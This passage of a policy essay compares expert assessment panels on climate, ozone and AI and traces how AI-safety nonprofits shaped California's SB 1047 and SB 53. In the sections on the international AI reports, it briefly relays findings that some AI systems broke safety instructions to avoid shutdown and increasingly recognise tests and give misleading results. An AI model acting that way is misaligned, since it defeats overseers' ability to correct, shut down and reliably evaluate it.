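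| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | The whole field | Nobody | None, as the principles required no halt | No agreed test | Many signatures |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Developers of models beyond GPT-4 | Governments, if they chose to act | Delayed products and perhaps a lost lead | The letter asked for verification but gave no method | No leading developer paused in response |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Researchers and funders, voluntarily | Nobody | None | Publications and grants | A shared list of research priorities |
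| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Leading developers in several countries | Governments acting together | None for signing, high for an actual slowdown | The signers want new tools for this | Support from OpenAI and Anthropic |

AI research is hard to limit partly because many companies and countries are involved, and partly because outsiders cannot easily observe research inside a company. Releases are easier to control because outsiders can see whether a product is on sale. Governments already have some power over the leading developers. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model.

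If researchers agree on what to study, a later agreement to stop work can be less burdensome. The Asilomar statement called for research into whether laboratory bacteria could survive and spread outside the lab, and by 1977 the evidence had persuaded specialists that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. The NIH could then relax its rules for a reason that researchers accepted. For AI, the most useful equivalent would be a way to verify what a company is training without exposing its trade secrets. Governments could then agree to a pause without relying on the companies' word.

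## How does an international scientific panel advise governments, and who decides what it may say?

Researchers who agree about a danger can inform governments through an assessment panel. The hard part of designing one is deciding how much control governments get over it. If governments choose the authors, set the questions or edit the findings, ministers are more likely to accept the report, but critics can more easily dismiss it as political. Climate scientists began in the 1980s with a panel that governments had almost no control over.

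### Why six scientists gave way to the IPCC

In 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria. They agreed that the first half of the 21st century would bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history. They also asked the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the non-governmental International Council of Scientific Unions to set up a task force. Each organisation nominated two experts, and the six became the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986.

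*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes what went wrong with the group, which had no money and no precise list of questions. It did not have to report to national governments, or even to the governing bodies of the organisations that had created it. One observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of those organisations. Gordon Goodman, one of the six members, got a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in 1987, but many of the others were too busy to have much say in them. Participants at the second workshop, in Bellagio, proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and set a maximum rate of sea level rise.

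Agrawala, who later worked for the panel that replaced the advisory group, objects that the scientific basis for such general limits was weak. Deciding how much warming is tolerable also required a value judgement, which scientists had no special qualification to make. The proposals came from workshop participants, not from the advisory group, which had the official mandate. In Pielke's terms, these participants were acting as issue advocates.

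Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just helped to negotiate a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted one on climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State to urge action. American agencies disagreed about how to answer. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency were open to a treaty but wanted governments involved in the science first. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach findings because they were "not prepared by government officials". It also had a rival assessment under way. The White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and that action would be expensive.

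The agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This gave the Department of Energy the official experts it wanted, gave the White House more time, and kept a treaty possible. WMO's governing bodies agreed in mid-1987. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first met in November 1988, and the advisory group last met in 1990.

*Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, suggests that the United States also wanted control over any discussion of cutting emissions. American officials chaired the IPCC's first working group on policy responses. They reportedly used the position to argue that domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent.

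A better reason for involving governments was to gain countries' trust. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who sat on the advisory group and then chaired the IPCC, told a sceptical colleague in the mid-1980s that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. Those countries had to believe the findings because a serious response to climate change could mean rebuilding the energy supply of most economies.

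Michael Oppenheimer, who took part in the 1987 workshops, credited them and a 1988 conference in Toronto with helping to spur the formation of the IPCC. Agrawala's dates contradict this, since WMO passed its resolution a few months before the workshops and a year before the Toronto conference, where participants called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The meetings may have made governments more interested in the new panel, but they did not cause its creation, and the advisory group contributed to it mainly because the group was unsatisfactory.

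### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's members are states, but scientists write its reports, under procedures that the panel has amended many times (IPCC, 2013). The work starts with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report and agree on its scope, budget and timetable. They can therefore exclude a question before scientists start writing the report.

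Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors. The bureau of each working group, a small elected committee, makes the final choice and can also add experts it knows from their publications. It has to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and veterans. Each team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

The first draft of an IPCC report goes to outside experts, who usually have eight weeks to comment. A revised draft then goes to both experts and governments for at least eight more weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors who did not write it and who, according to the InterAcademy Partnership, advise the authors on how to deal with the comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. This is far more checking than a journal article gets. For the 1995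 report on climate impacts, Agrawala counts 700 expert reviewers from 58 countries in the first round, with 20 to 60 per chapter.

Authors must express uncertainty in fixed terms. They rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", depending on how strong the evidence is and how far researchers agree. Where they can estimate a probability, "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a proposal discussed below, Bommasani (2025) values this vocabulary because it lets authors report a disagreement instead of forcing a consensus.

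Governments endorse each part of the work differently. They *accept* the long chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line. They *adopt* the longer part of the synthesis report section by section. They *approve* each summary for policymakers line by line, at a meeting the authors attend.

The summary is the part that ministers and journalists read, so governments fight over it. *The Politics of Approval*, a study that draws on interviews with participants, describes how this began. In 1990 Bolin wrote a summary of the first three reports, and governments could not agree on it. The Americans wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet delegation wanted the possible benefits to farming mentioned, and Brazil brought a new study that disputed the figures on deforestation. The meeting ended a day late, at four in the morning,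 with delegates on the podium shouting at one another.

The authors have some protection in these meetings, because a summary has to match the chapters it summarizes and they judge whether a proposed change does so. A government cannot easily insert a claim with no basis in the report, but it can get a sentence made vaguer or removed if the others give way. If delegates cannot agree, the rules adopted after the first report let them explain their differences and have them recorded.

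Line-by-line approval also gives a say to countries that had little part in the writing. Of the people who drafted the summaries for the two most recent full assessments, 60 per cent came from 14 countries, and about a third came from the United States, Germany and Britain. Approval gave developing countries their chance to contest how these drafters had framed the problem. They objected most fiercely to how the fifth assessment's report on cutting emissions grouped countries.

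Governments also use the IPCC to support decisions they have already made. After agreeing on controversial rules for forests and land use in the Kyoto Protocol, they asked the panel for a report on how carbon storage works, which gave them a scientific basis for putting the rules into practice. Researchers had done little work on the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C before governments wrote it into the Paris Agreement and invited the panel to study it. Governments and the panel therefore influence each other, and a treaty provision that matches an IPCC finding did not necessarily come from the scientists.

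Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, gave the strongest testimony for the panel's influence. Agrawala reports that Ripert thought the panel's intergovernmental form had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. If he was right, officials learned from taking part as well as from reading the reports. Agrawala adds that many people see the summaries as political bargains, and that this has at times damaged their credibility.

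A full assessment takes five to seven years, and governments can delay it further. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), governments again failed to agree on a timetable for the next reports in late 2025. Many wanted the reports ready for the Paris Agreement's 2028 review of progress, while others wanted more time to read the drafts. They agreed only to let work continue through 2026.

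### Ozone assessments and a treaty that waited for them

Governments had less control over the early ozone assessments. Peter Usher, an adviser to Tolba, told Agrawala that these were low-key and that scientists drove them. He said nobody could have repeated the method for climate because "politics caught up with ozone, climate change was born in politics".

The ozone panels also had a clearer job. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its parties to review the limits at least every four years from 1990. Before each review, expert panels must report on the science, the environmental effects, and the technical and economic options. Governments negotiate how to respond to these reports, but they do not approve them line by line. They tightened the limits at several early reviews. In 1990 they agreed that industrialised countries would stop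 producing the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

The timetable gave scientists a date on which governments had to consider their findings. It also let governments accept a modest limit at first and revise it when they knew more. But the design of the panels explains only part of the success. Agrawala thinks a convincing case can be made that in 1985, when governments signed the first ozone convention, the evidence on climate was at least as strong as the evidence on ozone. A group of influential governments supported the ozone talks, and banning some chemicals threatened much less of the economy than changing the energy supply would.

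### The International AI Safety Report

The first international assessment of AI risk had unusual freedom from governments. The British government commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and Bengio became its chair. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published by Britain's technology department, DSIT, gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" for the content. Pouget and colleagues describe this as full editorial control, under procedures that Britain alone set.

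Participating governments, the EU and the UN each named a representative to an expert advisory panel. The representatives could comment on drafts and record a dissent, but they could not block any of the text. Ireland's representative dissented in 2024 with a short note objecting that the tone was "excessively negative". In an IPCC approval session, the same objection could have held up the text until someone found a compromise.

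The *International AI Safety Report* covers only general-purpose AI, so it leaves out tools such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people. It also covers only risks, not benefits. This narrow scope let the authors work quickly. They presented the interim edition in Seoul in May 2024 and published the first full edition on January 29, 2025, in time for a summit in Paris. Ninety-six experts contributed, including the government nominees, who by then came from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

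AI research moves faster than journals can publish it, so the report also uses work that had not passed peer review. Its criteria for judging sources were their originality, impact and how openly they described their methods and limitations. It could not use secret or commercial data, although AI companies hold much of the most recent evidence.

The team published a shorter "Key Update" on the implications of new capabilities in October 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026. The second edition reported that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so developers might miss a dangerous ability before release. It also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

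### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much wider membership and a broader subject. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding document, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325), without a vote on August 26, 2025.

The resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates have to disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Every year the panel produces a summary report that should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can publish thematic briefs in between. It covers existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI.

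More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them early in 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. More than 70 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

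Lauren Lovelace, who represented the United States, objected that the panel went far beyond the UN's mandate and expertise, as Desmarais reports. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer. It also has two members from China, including Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*.

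Governments have no right to approve or edit the panel's text, but they appoint its members and question its co-chairs up to twice a year. They may also decide on the panel's future when they review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the panel, during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Panel members who want the work to continue therefore have some reason to avoid offending governments.

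The resolution also left out most of the rules for how the panel should work. Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. At the IPCC and the similar panel on biodiversity, an assembly of member states decides how experts prepare reports, make decisions and handle conflicts of interest. The AI panel's founding resolution does not specify who should settle these matters.

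### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on March 3, 2026, and published a preliminary report on July 1, about 17 weeks later. At the IPCC, the expert review and the joint review by experts and governments alone normally take 16 weeks together. The panel (2026) describes its text as a broad consensus and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

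The panel's examples of AI's benefits include AlphaFold, a system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins for use by over 3 million researchers. The panel also mentions earlier detection of breast cancer and tools that help health workers in poor areas in their own languages. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, though adoption is much lower in the global South than in the North. The United States has an estimated 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent.

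The panel describes some harms as already under way, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks, and chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes. It links such agreement to several severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal.

The panel's main concern about the future is controlling AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If this continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. There is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and the panel sees growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising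 tests and producing misleading results, which makes such behaviour harder to find before release.

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel found dozens of governance instruments in use but little measurement of whether they work.

The executive summary warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage the risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". IPCC authors would have to attach a probability or level of confidence to such a warning, but the summary gives neither. A minister who reads it learns that 40 experts broadly agree that catastrophe is possible, but not whether they think it remote or fairly likely. This is a weakness because ministers have to weigh this risk against others. The members might not have agreed on a number, but a calibrated scale would have let them report how much their estimates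 differed.

The panel mostly keeps to its mandate not to prescribe policy, although phrases such as "requires good governance" and calls for "dedicated investments and policies" come close to doing so. Its leaders were less restrained on the day of publication. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Maria Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". At the launch, Guterres summed up his own advice to governments as "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). As a politician, Guterres may give political advice, but a reader of the news coverage could easily mistake the slogan for a finding of the panel.

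### How the designs compare

The table also includes IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, which works much like the IPCC. According to the IPBES guide, its governments also approve the summary line by line and only accept the chapters. Pouget and colleagues say that in practice governments usually examine the summary in less detail.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who has the final say on the text | How often it reports | Subject |
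|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases | Three international organisations | The group itself | No fixed schedule | Greenhouse gases, with no precise mandate |
| IPCC | Governments and observers nominate, elected bureaus select | Governments, for the summary | Every five to seven years | Climate science, impacts and responses |
| Ozone panels | The treaty's parties set up the panels | The experts | At least every four years | Ozone science, effects, technology and economics |
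| IPBES | Governments and observers nominate, an expert committee selects | Governments, for the summary | About three years for each assessment | Biodiversity and the benefits people get from nature |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair leads the writers, governments nominate an advisory panel | The chair | Full editions in 2025 and 2026, with updates between | Risks of general-purpose AI |
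| UN panel on AI | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints | The panel | Every year, with thematic briefs | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |

### Credibility against legitimacy

Experts have the final say in both AI bodies, which protects the bodies' credibility. According to Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc in UN talks on AI, developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. He says Western countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke is not neutral, but his account fits the resolution, which creates no such channel.

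In 1987 the United States pressed for government involvement in climate assessment. Its reasons were partly tactical, and Western resistance to it in the AI talks may also be partly tactical. A state whose companies lead a technology has less to gain from letting 192 other states comment on a report about it.

The panel has members from China, Russia and the United States, but its independence lets it publish statements that their governments would probably not approve in a line-by-line review. For example, it warns in its executive summary that a concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability".

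Because governments do not approve the UN panel's text, their officials miss the education in committee that Ripert valued. An official who has argued over a summary for a week knows what it contains, and the official's government finds it awkward to disown the summary later. No government has that kind of stake in the panel's report. This matters most for the United States, which has three quarters of the computing power that the panel counted. Still, a right to approve the text would probably not have won American support. Lovelace objected to the UN dealing with AI governance at all, and a hostile government with a veto over the wording could have done more damage than one that stayed outside.

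The panel's independence from companies is a separate problem, and most governments agreed on it. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, which Oweke regards as a reason to doubt the panel's independence.

### When the evidence comes too late

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but may miss the chance to act if they wait for it. A climate report can take six years and still be usable because the climate system changes slowly, but an AI assessment that took as long would describe systems no longer in use.

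One answer is to publish faster, as both AI bodies do, but this means less checking. Oweke points out that the UN panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. A panel can also use a wider range of sources, including unpublished data from companies. Pouget and colleagues see the need for this but warn that competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest could affect what companies choose to share.

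Faster reports only shorten the delay. The Montreal Protocol addressed the delay differently, by having governments commit to a limit and a date for revising it. For AI, that might mean a modest testing requirement now, reviewed every year or two based on a panel's findings. Governments would then not have to settle the whole question on early evidence.

A government that acts before the evidence is in may also restrict something harmless, as some biologists think their colleagues did in 1974. The panel's executive summary does not develop this side of the dilemma. How much of each risk to accept is a value judgement, like the warming limits proposed at Bellagio. A panel can estimate how long a delay would last and what would be lost as a result, but it can't decide for governments which mistake is worse.

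The history of the ozone treaty suggests that better evidence may not be enough to make governments act. If Agrawala is right that climate scientists in 1985 had at least as strong a case as ozone scientists, weak evidence was not what held governments back on climate. AI is closer to climate than to ozone in this respect, because the economic stakes are high and the leading states do not want to fall behind.

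### Rival designs

In August 2024, before the UN had settled its plans, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could produce an assessment that was fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, so they proposed two. The UN would run a slow process like the IPCC's, in which governments would help write a broad report over several years. A separate group of independent scientists, hosted permanently by the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes, would publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The two would share some advisers and staff but keep their own procedures.

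The UN then created roughly the kind of panel that Pouget and colleagues had advised against, one made up of independent experts with a broad subject and a yearly deadline. They had feared that such a panel would dilute the discussion of AI risk and fail to win the political support that comes from involving governments. The first fear looks exaggerated so far, since the preliminary report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The second is more plausible after the American vote. There are now two expert-led reports, both with Bengio in a leading role, and no process in which governments work through the evidence together.

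Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy and thinks synthesis should remain its purpose. He sees a different gap, because no institution helps AI researchers form a consensus where none exists yet. He proposes that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, take on this task, beginning with small trials. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, so a position reached there would represent many more researchers than any appointed panel. The organisers would borrow from the IPCC, whose authors reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of a vote.

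The plan would suit questions that researchers can answer, such as whether a certain safety test measures what it claims to, but would be less helpful where the dispute is about values. Many company staff also attend NeurIPS, and the conference depends heavily on industry money. Bommasani believes the organisers can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those they use for reviewing papers. A finance minister in Nairobi or Brasília might not be convinced, because they had no part in choosing the questions or the participants. A consensus formed at NeurIPS would therefore be more useful as input to the UN panel than as a replacement for it. Bommasani wrote before the panel existed and leaves its role open in a later note.

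### What governments have done with the reports

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report in 2023 to inform the Paris summit of February 2025. The report reached them as intended, but at a bad time. The United States, the most important government at the summit, had a new administration by then, and Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

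The UN panel presented its preliminary report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Governments could discuss the findings but had no decision to make, since the Dialogue produces a summary by its co-chairs. For the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, the resolution requires the co-chairs to hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. This is the panel's closest equivalent to the ozone treaty's scheduled reviews, though the understandings would not be binding. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform the New York meeting.

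In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. At the opening on November 23, Guterres called for an international framework to manage AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026). He wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms, share lessons from serious incidents, and build the capacity to test AI for themselves. At the close he asked member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", the news agency dpa-AFX reported.

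These requests match the panel's findings about scattered rules, weak evaluation methods and countries that cannot assess frontier models, but the match is poor evidence that the panel caused them. The 2025 resolution included capacity-building before the panel had any members. Neither news agency mentions the panel in its account of the summit. Guterres cited recent outages, cyberattacks and warnings from AI developers. The record supports at most the claim that the panel gave him an authoritative text to quote while he pursued an agenda he already had.

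In a video message to the summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, a proposal from outside the UN process. He argued that companies should have to agree to its principles before they could sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could restrain the concentration of power in AI.

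Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a new Secretary-General will have to take up the framework or drop it. Governments have agreed only to hear from the panel again in May.

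## How have scientist-founded nonprofits affected AI laws?

Unlike the UN panel, which may not recommend laws, a nonprofit can help write a bill, find a legislator to introduce it and ask other members to vote for it. This work leaves better evidence than a panel's report does, because legislatures publish successive versions of a bill and record who backed each one. California's legislature also records a bill's *sponsor*, an outside organisation that helps a legislator develop the bill and get it passed.

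### What the nonprofits do for lawmakers

The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It calls itself the world's "oldest and largest AI think tank", although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is 14 years older. The institute says it has published a guide to what US federal agencies can do about AI, including their powers and budgets. It also sent proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan. One stated aim of the proposals was to protect the presidency from a loss of control over AI, presumably to make the danger relevant to him. In March 2026 the institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI.

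The Center for AI Safety lobbies through a separate organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The atomic scientists similarly kept their lobbying separate from tax-exempt fundraising in 1946. MIRI now mostly argues that nobody should build superintelligent AI with current methods. Its researcher Aaron Scher argued this on TVW, Washington State's public affairs channel.

LawZero and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI are less involved in legislation, though the association held its first conference in Paris just before governments met there for a summit in February 2025.

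Individual scientists also testify. Bengio and Russell appeared in July 2023 before a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, who later introduced a bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI risks. But Blumenthal had already questioned OpenAI's Sam Altman earlier in 2023, so he did not need the two scientists to tell him that the technology might be dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute also funded an 18-month project by the Federation of American Scientists, the oldest body in the field, on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. More than 300 people attended the project's workshops. Its final report, *Converging Risks* (2026), treats risk as the product of threat (who might cause harm), vulnerability (which weaknesses would let them) and consequence (how bad the result would be). AI can increase all three. It might help an attacker find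 a flaw in a hospital's software, make that software harder to understand, and leave less time to respond.

*Converging Risks* gives lawmakers three views of where AI is going. AI may be overhyped, may be a powerful but manageable technology like electricity, or may lead to systems people cannot control. The Federation asks lawmakers to identify which view a proposal assumes, what evidence would count against that view, and whether the evidence would arrive in time. This part is close to what Pielke calls honest brokering. The Federation then recommends its own measures, including more technical staff in government, better testing, incident reporting, and independent review of high-risk uses.

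The project ended on May 20, 2026, with a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced awards for Blumenthal, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth-led advocacy group Encode. The gala is good evidence of access but no evidence that the project influenced the senators, since the awards were for bills and campaigns they had already started.

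### SB 1047

California is a better test, because its legislature passed two bills on the same subject a year apart. The governor vetoed the first, took advice from a group of academics, and then signed the second.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode, then called Encode Justice. Only the first came from a scientist-founded body. The bill's ideas also came from outside these nonprofits. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Wiener had proposed AI safety legislation in September 2023 and said SB 1047 drew heavily on an executive order by President Biden.

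SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers. Analysts for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thought these requirements were the "bare minimum" Californians should expect, since the bill did not create a licensing system and forbade the use of models only in extreme cases.

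According to Fortune (2024), Bengio supported the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him. Other prominent computer scientists, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, publicly opposed it. Legislators could therefore find an eminent scientist on either side, as Congress could in October 1945.

Companies were divided too. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) lists Anthropic and Elon Musk among the bill's supporters. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against it. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), the coalition told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, and that the national government should set the rules. The Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9.

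Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and rejected the view that a state had no role. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a system was used and would apply strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted a law based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

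### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Li, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Scholars from their institutions did most of the writing. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments from universities, companies and civil society, and finished in June.

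The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which takes no position on any bill. Its central idea is "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so a government should use their knowledge but have someone else check their claims. As historical support, the group cited tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research on smoking, and energy companies, which had internal documents about the risks of climate change, so policymakers who relied on either industry's public statements had poor evidence. The group said AI companies do not necessarily have the same motives.

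For AI, Bommasani and colleagues cited an index that scores large developers on how much they disclose. In 2024 the average was 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent for the effects of models after release. The group favoured four main remedies:

- public reports on safety practices and on tests before release;
- evaluation by outsiders, with legal protection for researchers whom companies might otherwise ban or sue;
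- protection for whistleblowers;
- a system for reporting harmful incidents, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users.

The group also considered which developers a law should cover. It advised against limits based on a company's size, because a small firm can build an influential and risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Computing power is easier to measure but predicts risk poorly, so the group thought it worked best as a first filter. The group also said the state should be able to change whatever measure it chose.

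Scientists on the losing side of the SB 1047 debate still contributed to this work. Bengio reviewed the draft, and Bommasani and colleagues took their account of AI's capabilities and risks directly from the international report that he chairs. They summarised its findings on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks with "unclear but growing evidence". Wiener and the sponsors of SB 53 later quoted that summary to the legislature as a reason for the new bill. The finding thus passed from an international assessment panel through a state advisory group to the official analysis of a bill, which is unusually clear evidence of how such a panel's work reaches legislators. It was useful to people who already wanted a law, but it is unknown whether it changed a vote.

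### What reached SB 53

The state Senate passed a version of Wiener's second bill, SB 53, by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, 2025, three weeks before the working group's final report. In July Wiener amended the bill to include the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The analysis by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) includes a letter in which the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's new sponsors, and its allies match the bill to the report almost clause by clause.

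Legislators then weakened the bill with amendments on September 5, which are listed in an Assembly analysis (California Legislature, 2025). They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers.

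| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above $100 million in training cost and a set amount of computing | Measures of risk and impact where practical, with computing power as a first filter | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with a means of shutting the model down | Public disclosure of safety practices | Developers publish a plan and must follow it, but choose its standards |
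| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No position on release bans among its principles | No release ban |
| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | No compulsory audits |
| Incidents | Developers report to the attorney general | Developers must report, users may | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent, and the public may report |
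| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, perhaps even where no law was broken | Employees protected, contractors not |
| Supervision | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing authorities where possible | Existing emergency office and attorney general |
| Updating the scope | By the new board | Change the figures and, if needed, the measure itself | A state department advises the legislature every year |

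The law includes the working group's recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But SB 1047 had also contained versions of these, so the group cannot take sole credit for them. The September amendments removed independent evaluation, which the group had also recommended. The law's main duties depend on a company's revenue, contrary to the group's advice on company size.

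The sponsors cited the report in favour of the bill. Three business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, quoted its passage about DeepSeek to argue that the revenue threshold was wrong, and cited its warning that developers should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully. The report had authority with both sides because Governor Newsom had commissioned it. This is also a reason to be wary of the sponsors' clause-by-clause comparison. They needed his signature, so they had reason to present the bill as his own experts' idea, whatever its origin.

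Encode and Economic Security California Action remained sponsors, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not. The Senate's list of supporters omits the fund, MIRI, LawZero and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It does include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. The scientist-founded nonprofits were therefore less prominent in the successful campaign than in the failed one.

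Companies opposed SB 53 less strongly than the 2024 bill. Anthropic supported it and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further, but they thanked him for his changes. They had called the 2024 bill beyond repair. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), so the added provisions had ended the bill's unanimous support there. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the 2024 bill.

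### Why the comparison proves little about advice

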